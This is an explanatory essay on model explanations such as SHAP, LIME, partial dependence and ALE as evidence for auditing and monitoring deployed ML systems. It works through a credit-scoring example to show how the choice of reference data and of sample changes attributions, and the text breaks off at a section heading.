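# Model explanations as evidence in auditing and monitoring deployed machine-learning systems

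## What do auditors and monitors want from a model explanation?

A model explanation is an output that describes how a machine-learning model's predictions depend on its inputs or internal parts. Banks, insurers and hospitals use such models to make or prepare decisions about people. Many of the models are too complex for anyone to follow from input to output, so an explanation gives something more manageable, such as a ranking of the inputs that counted most in a decision. Auditors and monitoring teams use explanations as evidence about systems already in use, and how good that evidence is depends on what they want to conclude from it. According to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), financial supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the models behind their critical activities, so that supervisors can judge whether the outputs are appropriate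 and hold the firms to account.

### A refused loan

*Do Not Explain Without Context* (Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues, 2021) presents a credit-scoring model small enough to check by hand. Its two features, or input variables, are wages and savings. Each unit of wages adds five thirds of a point to the score, and each unit of savings adds two thirds. One applicant has wages of 40 and savings of 35, and so scores 90. (The paper prints these two values in the opposite order, but its stated results fit only the order used here.) The paper sets no cut-off, so suppose the bank lends only at 120 points or more. The applicant falls 30 points short, and the bank refuses the loan.

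Nobody needs an explanation of a model this simple, because its two weights describe it completely. The model is useful for checking explanations, since a reader can compare any explanation with the weights. Faithfulness is the match between an explanation and what the model computes. Large models usually have no such simple description to compare an explanation with.

Several parties have an interest in the refusal. The provider is the organisation that controls the model and usually supplies its explanations. Here it is either the bank or the vendor that sold it the model. The applicant is the affected person. An auditor may come in to judge the model, and a monitoring team watches it from month to month.

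In an audit, someone other than the people who built a system assesses it against a stated criterion. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, add that the assessment must be systematic and based on evidence. Explanations are one kind of evidence, along with documentation, system logs and data. An organisation's own audit team can carry out an internal audit, while audit firms, researchers, civil society or public bodies carry out external ones. Outsiders trust internal audits less, partly because organisations rarely share the results. Much of what is called an audit does not meet the definition. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how AI components fit into larger systems, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and that over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role.

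An audit's verdict can depend on which criterion the auditor applies. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending in the US criminal justice system. The news organisation ProPublica objected that the tool's false positive rate, the rate at which it wrongly flagged people as likely to reoffend, was higher for Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same risk in each racial group. Both sides relied on the same data, and they could not have determined which criterion ought to apply from any explanation of the model, however faithful.

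Monitoring means repeatedly checking a system in use to notice when its behaviour or quality changes. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) treat monitoring as starting when a system goes into at least partial working operation. They divide it into six categories: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), compliance (whether it follows the relevant rules), operations, human factors, security and large-scale impacts. Model explanations bear most directly on the first two. If the bank bought its model from a vendor, its monitoring team is at a disadvantage. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which deals with bought-in language models, observes that monitoring then falls to a party that neither changes the model nor sees when it changes.

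The parties want different things from an explanation. The auditor needs grounds for a verdict. The monitoring team needs to know whether anything has changed since the last check and whether the change matters. Some of the data scientists interviewed for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) wanted to check whether the features that were drifting were also important to the model. The applicant wants to know why the bank said no, because a person needs some justification of a refusal in order to contest it (*Goals of Interpretability*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning).

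The people who examine a model differ in how much of the system they can access. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams typically have full access to the model and its training, third-party auditors have partial access under controlled conditions, and regulators have a level of access between the two. Outside researchers and ordinary users can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

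### The main kinds of explanation

Many common methods need only that last kind of access and some data. Molnar's *Methods Overview*, from the same textbook, describes a shared procedure: alter a sample of cases, collect the model's predictions for the altered cases, and aggregate those predictions. The methods differ in what they alter and what they aggregate.

**Feature attribution** gives each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. The numbers must add up to the gap between that prediction and some point of comparison, so they can't be calculated without one. For the refused applicant, the comparison could be a customer with wages of 70 and savings of 50, who therefore scores 150. The gap is 60 points, of which wages account for 50 and savings for 10. The best-known attribution methods, the SHAP family, use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a total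 among contributors, to divide the gap.

**Permutation importance** measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. To test wages, the analyst shuffles the wages column among all customers and measures how much worse the model predicts repayment. The result describes the customers as a group, so it doesn't explain why the applicant was refused. The method also requires known outcomes, and the bank will never learn whether she would have repaid, so the analyst can't include her in the measurement without a guess.

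A **partial dependence plot** shows how the model's average prediction changes as one feature varies. The analyst sets everyone's wages to 40, leaves their savings unchanged and averages the scores, then does the same for 41, 42 and so on. For this model, the curve is a straight line that rises five thirds of a point per unit of wages. The analyst can also draw the curve for the applicant alone, holding her savings at 35, and it reaches the cut-off at wages of 58.

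**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the model near one case. It generates slightly altered copies of the applicant, obtains the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results, with the closest copies counting most. With access to the scores, it would recover the two weights, because the credit model is itself linear. With only the decisions, it could wrongly indicate that neither wages nor savings has any influence, because copies that differ from the applicant by up to ten units in either feature all score below 120 points and are refused.

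**Anchors** are rules under which the decision stays the same whatever the other features are. For the applicant, "wages of 40 or less and savings below 80" is such a rule, because anyone who fits it is refused. The method generally accepts rules that hold in almost all cases, so if hardly any customers have savings of 80 or more, "wages of 40 or less" will do nearly as well alone. An anchor identifies conditions that reliably lead to refusal, but it doesn't show how the applicant could avoid it.

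A **counterfactual explanation** describes a nearby input that would have received a different decision. The applicant would have got the loan with wages of 58 and unchanged savings, with savings of 80 and unchanged wages, or with wages of 52 and savings of 50. All three statements are correct. Which input is "nearest" depends on how one weighs a unit of wages against a unit of savings, and the model does not determine that weighting.

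Some of these methods are easier to verify than others. Molnar notes that counterfactuals and single-case curves directly reflect the model's raw predictions, whereas SHAP and LIME are a kind of model on top of the model. He doubts that SHAP and LIME suit high-stakes justification. An auditor with access to the credit model can test a counterfactual by entering 58 and 35 and looking at the result, but no single query can confirm that wages account for 50 points out of 60.

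Attribution, LIME, anchors and counterfactuals are local explanations, which concern one prediction and are valid at most in a region around that case. Permutation importance and partial dependence are global and describe the model's average behaviour over many cases. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues associate global explanations with developers, validators and regulators, and local ones with customers. This is a sensible first approximation, but an auditor who investigates a single complaint needs a local explanation, and analysts often average local attributions over thousands of customers and present the result as a description of the whole model.

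### Four sets of data

All these methods use data as well as a model, and it is easy to lose track of which data. Woźnica and colleagues distinguish between the data used to train a model, to test it, and to explain it, and treat the choice of comparison cases as a further decision. In the bank's case, the four sets would be as follows.

- Training data: the past loans from which a learning algorithm derives the model's weights.
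- Validation data: separate loans, on which the bank measures how well the model predicts.
- Reference data: the cases with which a prediction is compared, and from which a method fills in the values of features that it treats as absent. The customer with wages of 70 and savings of 50 was a reference set of one. Many authors write "background data".
- Exploratory sample: the cases for which somebody computes explanations and then inspects or averages them. If the auditor looks only at the refused applicant, she is the whole sample.

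One table of customers can fill several of these roles. An analyst might use the training data as reference data because they are already available. A partial dependence plot can take its savings figures from the same customers it averages over. This is fine in itself, but each role requires a separate choice. An auditor with good reasons for examining last month's refusals may still have to decide whether to compare them with all customers or with those who repaid.

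A monitoring team may find that the ranking of features in June differs from the ranking in May. The model may have changed, different people may have applied, or a colleague may have refreshed the reference data. Unless the team has kept a record of all three, it cannot tell from the rankings alone what caused the difference.

### Claims about the model, the data and the world

An auditor who reads that wages counted for 50 points might want to say that the model uses wages, that wages and repayment go together in the bank's records, or that higher wages make people more likely to repay. The first claim is about the model, the second about the data and the third about the world, but auditors can switch between them in a single paragraph of a report. Before there is a model to explain, somebody records part of the world as data and an algorithm turns the data into a model, and something can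 get lost or added at each step.

Evidence that the model uses wages does not show that wages correlate with repayment in the records, since a badly trained model can put weight on noise. A correlation between rent payments and repayment in the records does not show that the model uses rent, which may not even be among its inputs. Evidence that better-paid customers repay more often, or even a sound causal explanation of why they do, is not evidence about what this model has learned.

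Some attribution methods produce explanations that reflect correlations in the data as well as the model's behaviour. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to handle correlated features. The "true to the model" approach breaks the correlation, so only features that the model uses can receive credit. The "true to the data" approach preserves it, so a feature that the model never uses can receive credit because it carries information about one that the model does use. For example, if a lending model uses wages but not rent, and rent rises with wages, the second approach could include rent in the explanation of an applicant's refusal, even though moving to a different flat would not change her score. The paper therefore recommends the first approach for a refused borrower and the second for a biologist looking for the genes behind a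 drug response.

Some audit questions require claims about both the model and the data. Suppose a bank leaves ethnicity out of its model but includes the postcode. Ethnicity is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law restricts discrimination, and the postcode may act as a proxy, a feature that carries information about it. To show this, the auditor has to establish both that the model uses the postcode and that postcode and ethnicity are associated in the data, because neither finding is a problem on its own.

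Claims about the world need the most support. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) argues for separating the audit of a model from its use to learn about a phenomenon. An auditor is sceptical of the model and checks it against known facts or norms, while a scientist trusts it enough to learn from it, ideally after several rounds of auditing. An auditor may reasonably ask how the credit model treats someone with tiny wages and enormous savings even if no such customer exists, but the answer would not help an economist studying repayment. Even with a good model and suitable methods, a scientist learns only about associations unless she makes further assumptions about causes. It can therefore be correct that the applicant would have got the loan with wages of 58, while it remains unknown whether those wages would make the applicant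 a safer borrower.

### Missed faults and false alarms

An auditor can miss a fault by passing a system that violates the criterion, or raise a false alarm by reporting a violation that does not exist. Explanations can contribute to either error. If the bank's model relies on postcode but the explanation shows only wages and savings, the auditor may clear a discriminatory model. If the explanation assigns importance to a feature the model never uses, she may accuse the bank of using it.

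A missed fault mostly harms rejected applicants, while a false alarm mostly harms the provider, at least until the auditor's warnings lose their credibility. A stricter threshold for raising the alarm leads to fewer false alarms but more missed faults. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore want to treat auditing as a statistical problem, in which the auditor estimates the risk that a system violates a requirement and reports the uncertainty of that estimate. This is more pressing for monitors because they repeat their checks. A daily check with a one per cent chance of a false alarm will produce three or four false alarms in a year in which nothing goes wrong.

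Either error can occur even when an explanation looks impressive. Before relying on an explanation, an auditor or monitoring team has to know whether it can support claims about the model, the data or the world, and under what conditions.

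## How does the choice of reference data change an explanation?

The refused applicant's attributions came from a comparison with one particular customer. A different comparison can change them, even though the model and the applicant stay the same. An analyst who uses Shapley values has to decide which cases to compare the applicant with, and how to use those cases to fill in the features that the calculation treats as absent. Either decision can change which feature ranks highest, and even whether a feature counts for or against the applicant.

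### How Shapley values divide a prediction

Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule in 1953 for games in which a team earns a payoff together. Suppose the players join the team one at a time. Each arrival raises or lowers the payoff by an amount that can depend on who is already there. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all the orders in which the team could assemble. When analysts apply the rule to a model, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. In a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

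φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The value function v(S) stands for the model's prediction when only the features in S are known. This takes some construction, because a credit model can't run on wages alone. The usual solution is to keep the applicant's own values for the features in S, take the other values from a reference case and run the model. The analyst does this for every reference case and averages the results. If S is empty, all the values come from the reference cases, so v is the average prediction for the reference data. If S contains every feature, v is the applicant's own prediction. The contributions along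 any order add up to the difference between the two, and therefore

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = applicant's prediction − average prediction for the reference data

For a linear model the formula becomes very simple. Let the prediction be b + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, and let μᵢ be the mean of feature i in the reference data. Before feature i joins, its values come from the reference cases and add βᵢμᵢ to the average prediction. Afterwards the applicant's own value adds βᵢxᵢ. Nothing else changes, so the contribution is the same in every order:

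φᵢ = βᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ)

The coefficient comes from the model, the value from the applicant and the mean from the reference data. A feature can therefore get an attribution of zero either because the model doesn't use it or because the applicant's value equals the reference mean.

### One applicant, four comparisons

In the wages-and-savings example of Woźnica and colleagues, customers who default have average wages of 25 and average savings of 40, while customers who repay average 75 and 60. (The wages and savings labels are swapped from the paper's, as they were for the applicant. Under the paper's labels, her wages would be below both groups' averages and could not get the positive attribution it reports for the whole population.) Defaulters make up a large share of the customers, but the paper gives no figure. If the share is 90%, the average customer has wages of 30 and savings of 42, and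 scores 78.

The applicant, with wages of 40 and savings of 35, scores 90. Her attributions follow from the linear formula, using the model's weights of 5/3 for wages and 2/3 for savings as coefficients.

| Reference data | Average score | Gap | Wages | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 78 | +12 | +16.7 | −4.7 |
| Defaulters only | 68.3 | +21.7 | +25.0 | −3.3 |
| Payers only | 165 | −75 | −58.3 | −16.7 |
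| One customer (wages 70, savings 50) | 150 | −60 | −50 | −10 |

The applicant's wages look like her strong point when she is compared with all customers, so a loan officer might advise her to work on her savings, but when she is compared with payers, her wages are a much larger shortfall than her savings. Woźnica and colleagues prefer the comparison with payers because she wants to know what she would have to do to get a loan. It does suit her question better, but she is 30 points below the cut-off assumed earlier and the average payer is 45 points above it, so −58.3 is not the distance she has to cover. A comparison with customers who only just qualified would fit her question more closely.

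*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) proves that an attribution against a set of reference cases is the average of the attributions against each case in the set. The figure of +16.7 therefore combines nine parts of +25.0 with one part of −58.3, and does not describe her position relative to either group. It also depends on the mix of customers. Once payers make up more than 30% of them, average wages exceed 40 and the attribution for wages turns negative. This could happen at a bank whose customers became more reliable, without any change to its model.

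Averaging across reference cases can also make an important feature seem trivial. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of bicycle rentals and found that the hour of the day had a tiny average attribution, even though it had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the comparisons with single reference cases. Its positive and negative attributions cancelled out in the average.

The effect on the partial dependence plot is milder in this example. The curve for wages has the same slope whichever customers the savings figures come from. If the analyst switches from all customers to payers, the curve moves up by 12 points, so it reaches the cut-off at wages of 48 instead of about 55.

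### Real loans and a goalkeeper

Woźnica and colleagues found similar reversals in real credit records. They trained a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, on ten features from a public dataset, and chose a customer who had defaulted although the model's prediction was close to the median. Monthly income was the most important feature when they compared this customer with all customers or only with those who had repaid. When they compared the customer with defaulters, income mattered less than the number of times the customer had been 90 days late and the share of available credit in use. Credit use lowered the predicted risk relative to defaulters but raised it relative to the other two groups. The results for all customers resembled those for payers because most people in the data had repaid.

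The paper recommends comparing this customer with defaulters, because the bank wants to know why the model did not assign a higher risk to someone who later defaulted. It recommends comparing the refused applicant with payers. No single reference group is right for credit models in general, because the bank and the applicant ask different questions.

The other case is a model that predicts a footballer's market value from data for the video game FIFA 19. The goalkeeper Yuriy Lodygin has a rating of 82 for goalkeeping reflexes. When he is compared with all players, his reflexes raise his predicted value more than any other feature, because most footballers are not goalkeepers. When he is compared with other goalkeepers, his reflexes still raise it, but by less. When he is compared with the most valuable goalkeepers, his reflexes lower it, because those players have better reflexes. If Lodygin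 wants to know where to improve, only the comparison with the most valuable goalkeepers directs him to his reflexes.

Narrowing the reference group can leave the top feature the same but change how much other features contribute. Merrick and Taly examined a model's rejection of a high-income borrower whose predicted risk of default was 0.28. The number of recently opened accounts contributed most whether the borrower was compared with all applications (0.10) or only with accepted ones (0.11). But the contributions of credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio were each 0.00 in the first comparison and between 0.02 and 0.03 in the second. An auditor who made only the first comparison might have concluded that these three features played no part.

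Some reference data are poor. For a model of people's incomes, Merrick and Taly filled in absent features with values drawn evenly from the whole possible range. Almost the entire attribution then went to capital gains, although the person had none, like over 90% of the people in the data. Values drawn this way are almost never exactly zero, so the calculation compared the person with an artificial population in which almost everyone had capital gains.

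Analysts may also change the reference data unintentionally, for instance when they save computing time by replacing a large reference set with a random sample or a few cluster centres. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats these as different kinds of change. Results from a random sample vary from run to run but still estimate the attribution for the full data. Cluster centres define a new reference distribution, which changes the quantity being estimated, so more computation would not make the two results converge.

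### Two ways to fill in what is missing

The calculations above used savings figures from any customer in the reference data, regardless of wages. This is **marginal** filling-in, which Chen and colleagues call "true to the model". **Conditional** filling-in, which they call "true to the data", uses savings figures only from customers whose wages are similar to the applicant's. Some authors call the two rules "interventional" and "observational", or "off-manifold" and "on-manifold".

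In the credit example, payers have more of both wages and savings, so the two features rise together. A customer with wages of 40 is almost certainly a defaulter, so conditional filling-in gives her the defaulters' average savings of 40 instead of the overall average of 42 that the marginal rule used. Likewise, given savings of 35, it fills in wages of 25 instead of 30. Her attributions against all customers become +20.2 for wages and −8.2 for savings, compared with +16.7 and −4.7 before. Both pairs add up to 12, so the sum cannot be used to choose between them.

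A reader can't tell from the term "SHAP values" alone whether an analyst used the conditional or the marginal form. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional form as standard. But *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) notes that Kernel SHAP, a widely used implementation, fills in absent features from their marginal distribution by default.

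The difference is largest when one feature duplicates another. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an example of this type. Suppose a model outputs x₁, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and both average 0 in the reference data. For an applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 4, the prediction is 4.

- Marginal: knowing x₂ alone leaves the expected prediction at 0, because x₁ still comes from the reference data at random. Feature x₁ gets 4 and x₂ gets 0.
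- Conditional: knowing x₂ alone raises the expected prediction to 4, because any reference case with x₂ = 4 also has x₁ = 4. Whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, so on average each gets 2.

Now let x₂ be a protected attribute and x₁ a perfect proxy for it. An auditor would correctly conclude from the marginal result that the model does not use the protected attribute, but if she stops there she will clear a model that treats people exactly as if it did. She would conclude from the conditional result that the protected attribute accounts for half the prediction. This is a false alarm if she means that the model uses the attribute as an input, but she is right if she means that the prediction carries information about it. Even then, "half" only reflects how the rule splits credit between two copies.

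Conditional attribution would also give 2 and 2 if the model read only x₂, or the average of the two features. Marginal attribution distinguishes the model that reads x₁ (4 and 0) from the model that reads x₂ (0 and 4), although both would treat every real applicant identically. That difference matters if the audit criterion prohibits using the attribute as an input, and much less if the criterion concerns how different groups fare.

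### True to the model or true to the data?

Janzing and colleagues argue that only the marginal rule is right for explaining a model. They treat the model as a mechanism whose inputs cause its output. To find the effect of one input, an experimenter sets it to a new value and leaves the others alone. Conditional filling-in instead adjusts the other inputs to whatever usually accompanies the new value. The argument requires no theory of what causes what outside the computer, because it concerns the number in the application's wages field, not the person's wages.

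They support the argument with experiments on linear models, including some trained on real smartphone sensor data with correlated features. The marginal values came closer to the correct answer, which they defined as coefficient × (value − mean). But this is the formula for marginal values, so the experiments were almost certain to favor them. The experiments show that software can compute marginal values accurately when features are correlated, but they can't show that an auditor should want them.

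The loan experiment of Chen and colleagues has a similar weakness. They ranked each loan applicant's features by attribution, set them to the average one after another, and measured how quickly the predicted odds of default fell. The odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking. In a model of this type, however, the marginal ranking starts with the feature that changes the output most when set to the average, so it was bound to do well. The test does suit a borrower who wants a different answer from this particular model, provided that she can change one feature without changing the others.

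The main objection to marginal filling-in is that it can create impossible people. Lee and colleagues describe a 35-year-old whose loan application a model rejected. To explain the rejection, Kernel SHAP combined the applicant's age with the life stage "older", taken from a 63-year-old, and ranked life stage as the top feature. When the researchers allowed only combinations consistent with the database, age ranked first and life stage got zero. They regard this as the more faithful explanation. But excluding impossible cases can hide an input that the model uses, which is a drawback for an auditor. This model does respond to life stage, because otherwise the marginal attribution would also have been zero.

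Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, give evidence that impossible cases make explanations less accurate. They built artificial data with 20 features that normally agree with one another, and made outliers in which the first five features disagreed with the rest. A detector found every outlier, so a correct explanation would give those five features the largest attributions. Explanations with marginal filling-in failed to do this in a quarter of cases when there was little noise, and in two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations failed far less often. The marginal calculation had combined normal cases into new outliers and averaged over the detector's outputs for them.

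In another experiment, they trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data, yet its marginal attribution for sex, averaged over the data, was zero. The conditional attributions hardly changed. Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal explanations can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute. The marginal figure correctly showed that the retrained model had stopped using the sex column, but a provider could use it in a discrimination audit to suggest that women now fare better when almost nothing has changed for them.

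Conditional attribution can reflect such hidden dependence, even on features that are not inputs. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model on health survey data without body mass index. When they included the index in a conditional explanation, it received credit through correlated inputs such as waist circumference. They suggest this could help detect reliance on an excluded sensitive feature, though an analyst could also look for proxies with a simple correlation analysis.

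In practice, nobody knows the conditional distribution, so analysts must estimate it. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that conditional attributions are highly sensitive to sparse data. Suppose, for example, that the refused applicant is in the reference data and that no other customer has wages of exactly 40 or savings of exactly 35. An analyst who conditions on exact matches will find only her, whichever feature comes first. Wages and savings then each get half of the 12-point gap, and would do so under any model that gave the same scores. To avoid this, the analyst must decide which customers are similar enough to count as matches, and the attributions depend on that decision.

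The rule's practical effect varies. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of Shapley values on five risk datasets, including real financial transactions. They used the same approximation technique throughout so that any differences would come from the definitions, not the software. Two versions that ignore the link between absent and present features largely agreed. The conditional version differed from them, spreading credit over more features and reacting more strongly to small changes in the input. It was also harder to approximate. The fast approximation picked the same top feature as a slower calculation 63% of the time, compared with 80% for the ordinary marginal version.

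The marginal rule is better for an auditor who wants to show that a model uses a certain input. If the calculation is exact, a nonzero attribution proves that the model responds to the feature for at least some combinations of inputs. Zero is weaker evidence, since positive and negative effects may have cancelled. Conditional attribution is more useful for finding out whether decisions carry information about a protected attribute, but it can't show how that information gets into the decisions.

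### The Bank of England staff simulation

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino argued more broadly that the common explanation methods become unreliable once features are even mildly correlated. The blog publishes staff members' own views, not the Bank's.

The study generated two datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, one with independent features and one with modestly correlated features (median strength about 0.20). In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The study trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network on each dataset, and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance. It then measured how well these rankings agreed with the ranking by the true weights, on a scale where 1 means the same order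 and 0 means no relation. The procedure was repeated 500 times.

With independent features, agreement was close to 1 for all the methods. With correlated features, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs produced negative values. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

These are large effects, but the "true weights" are the ones that generated the data, not the ones in the trained models. Suppose repayment depends only on wages, rent rises with wages, and a trained model puts half its weight on rent. An explanation that gives rent half the credit is faithful to the model, but it would score badly in this test. The simulation measures whether a model and its explanation together recover the process behind the data, so it does not isolate errors in the explanation.

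The choice of benchmark may not account for the whole decline. A linear regression on 50,000 rows with mild correlations should closely recover the true weights unless the noise is very large, so the two benchmarks should nearly coincide for that model. The decline may also occur because average attributions depend on both a feature's weight and how widely it varies, while a ranking by weights alone leaves out the variation. Cickovic and Serafino do not report comparing the explanations with the fitted models, which would have helped to separate the causes.

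Cickovic and Serafino mention conditional SHAP, which relaxes the independence assumption, but consider it impractical at large scale. It would be a poor fix for low scores on this test, because splitting credit between correlated features would tend to move a ranking away from the true weights. Their suggestion to report attributions for groups of related features works better. In the example with the copied feature, the group of x₁ and x₂ gets 4 under either rule. However, an auditor can then no longer see whether the model used the protected attribute or its proxy.

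The simulation is good evidence that a feature ranking shouldn't be read as a list of what affects repayment in the real world, but it does not show that the explanation methods misdescribe the models.

### Choosing and stating the comparison

Merrick and Taly do not regard dependence on reference data as a defect. They cite psychological research arguing that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. A student who gets a B+ from grading software wants to know why it wasn't an A−, so the useful references are the submissions that got an A−, not all submissions. On this view, +16.7 and −58.3 are both correct attributions for the applicant's wages. The first helps explain why she scores above the average customer and the second why she scores below the average payer, so they seem contradictory only when reported without those comparisons.

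Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every local additive attribution method depends on choices such as which reference to use or what it means for a feature to be absent. They want researchers to report these choices along with the results. For conditional attributions, the comparison cases change with each set of known features, so a reader needs to know both the reference data and how the analyst estimated which cases were similar.

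The reply is convincing, but a clearly stated reference can still be a bad one. Merrick and Taly's own toy example is a hiring model that accepts every man and rejects every woman, with an applicant pool that is 90% male. When they explain a man's acceptance with marginal attribution, sex gets only 0.10, because the average prediction is already 0.9. Sex would get 1.0 with a reference group of women but zero with a reference group of men, and in that case the employer could truthfully report that sex made no difference compared with other male applicants.

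Woźnica and colleagues therefore advise auditors to specify the explanation data themselves. They suggest the training data as a good choice because it is most directly linked to the model. That is reasonable for a general description of a model, but in the hiring example it would produce the figure of 0.10. An auditor looking for sex discrimination there should compare the accepted men with women.

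## How does the sample of cases examined change the finding?

After choosing the reference data, an auditor also has to choose whose predictions to explain. To describe a model as a whole, she averages the explanations for a sample of cases, and a different mix of people can produce a different average. Much explanation software also draws its own random samples, so two runs on the same applicant can rank the applicant's features differently.

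### Two ways to draw an average curve

The partial dependence plot is the simplest of these averages. Its height at a value z is the average prediction when everyone in the sample has that value:

PD(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(z, oᵢ)

Here f is the model, n is the number of cases, and oᵢ stands for the other features of case i. Like marginal filling-in, this can create unrealistic cases. In the credit example, the curve's height at wages of 75 includes scores for people with a payer's wages and a defaulter's savings. A flexible model's predictions for such people can be far off.

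In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid such combinations.

1. Divide the range of the feature into intervals with roughly equal numbers of cases.
2. For each case in an interval, run the model with the feature at the upper end and again at the lower end, leave everything else unchanged, and take the difference.
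3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains z, and shift the finished curve so that its mean is zero.

As a formula:

ALE(z) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, oᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, oᵢ) ] − c

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to z, and the inner sum runs over the nₖ cases in interval k, which extends from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ. The constant c centres the curve.

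For customers with wages between 35 and 45, every difference in the credit model's scores is 16.7 points, because each customer's savings appear in both scores and cancel out. This is why the analyst uses differences. If she averaged the scores of customers at each wage level instead, she might get 68.3 at wages of 25 and 165 at wages of 75. The slope would then be 1.93 per unit rather than 1.67, because it would include the effect of better-paid customers' extra savings.

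Apley tested the methods on 200 artificial cases with two closely correlated features. The partial dependence plot of a fitted regression tree was badly wrong at low values of the first feature because it averaged in predictions for a region without any data. The ALE curve stayed close to the true effect, but "true" here refers to the process that generated the data, as it does in the Bank of England staff simulation. The partial dependence plot correctly showed what the tree would predict in the empty region, which an auditor may want to know if unusual applicants could turn up there.

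ALE also runs the model only twice per case, while a partial dependence plot with 50 points runs it 50 times per case. This matters to an outside auditor who can submit only a limited number of queries.

### Opposite effects that cancel

Suppose that a model's prediction rises by 1 for each unit of x in group A and falls by 1 in group B. If a share p of the sample belongs to group A, the slope of the partial dependence plot is

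p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

In a 50/50 sample the slope is 0, and in an 80/20 sample it is 0.6. An auditor with the first sample would conclude that the model ignores x, and an auditor with the second would conclude that x raises the prediction. Neither would notice that x lowers the prediction for everyone in group B. If x is work experience, the prediction is a hiring score and group B is women, both auditors would miss that the model gives women lower scores for having more experience, which may be the most important fact about it.

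The sample can become lopsided by accident. If the company keeps full records only for people it interviewed, and interviewed few from group B, an audit of those records will use something like the 80/20 sample even if the applicants were evenly split. A monitoring team could also see the slope climb from 0 to 0.6 over a year because fewer people from group B applied.

ALE can produce a different curve, but it does not solve this problem. If both groups are equally common at every value of x, the ALE curve has the same slope as the partial dependence plot. Suppose instead that x runs from 0 to 10, with everyone below 5 in group B and everyone above 5 in group A. The ALE curve then falls by 5 and rises by 5, while the partial dependence plot for the 50/50 sample remains flat. The V shape correctly describes how the prediction responds to small changes in x for the people found at each value,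 but not how raising x across the whole range would affect any one person, since nobody belongs to both groups. Apley warns against interpreting such curves on their own when features interact strongly.

SHAP rankings avoid cancellation in another way: analysts usually rank features by the average size of their attributions, ignoring sign, so x would appear important even in the 50/50 sample. But the ranking would not show that x helps one group and harms the other. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove that a feature can have larger SHAP importance than another and yet no overall upward or downward trend. They suggest printing a regression coefficient beside each importance score to show direction. In the 50/50 example, this coefficient would also be zero if x is distributed alike in both groups. Their table also reports how well the regression reproduces the model's predictions,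 and a poor fit would give the auditor reason not to rely on the zero.

### One curve per person

The usual remedy is to draw the curves before averaging them. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, which show one curve for each case. A partial dependence plot shows the average of these curves. In a simulation with 1,000 cases, the outcome rose by 5 per unit of one feature when another feature was zero or above, and fell by 5 otherwise. The fitted model's partial dependence plot was nearly flat, even though the individual curves formed two groups, one rising and one falling.

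They found a milder version in data on house prices in Boston. On average, the age of the homes in a neighbourhood barely affected the predicted price. Colouring the curves by the number of rooms showed that predicted prices rose with age where homes were large and fell where they were small. To make such patterns easier to see, they start all the curves from the same point, or plot the slopes instead of the predictions. If the model has no interactions, so that a feature's effect never depends on other features, all the slope curves coincide, as they do for the credit model.

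An auditor who draws these plots has to know which feature to colour by. If nobody recorded the applicants' ethnicity, she may see two bundles of curves and not know who is in them. Some newer methods search for the subgroups automatically. In an example from *GRANITE* (2026), the marginal and conditional curves for temperature and humidity disagreed, but they matched closely after the method split the data by hour and temperature. Subgroups found this way share similar model behaviour but may not match the groups that discrimination law protects, so a fairness auditor should draw separate curves for the protected groups even if the algorithm proposes a different split.

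### How large a sample, and from where?

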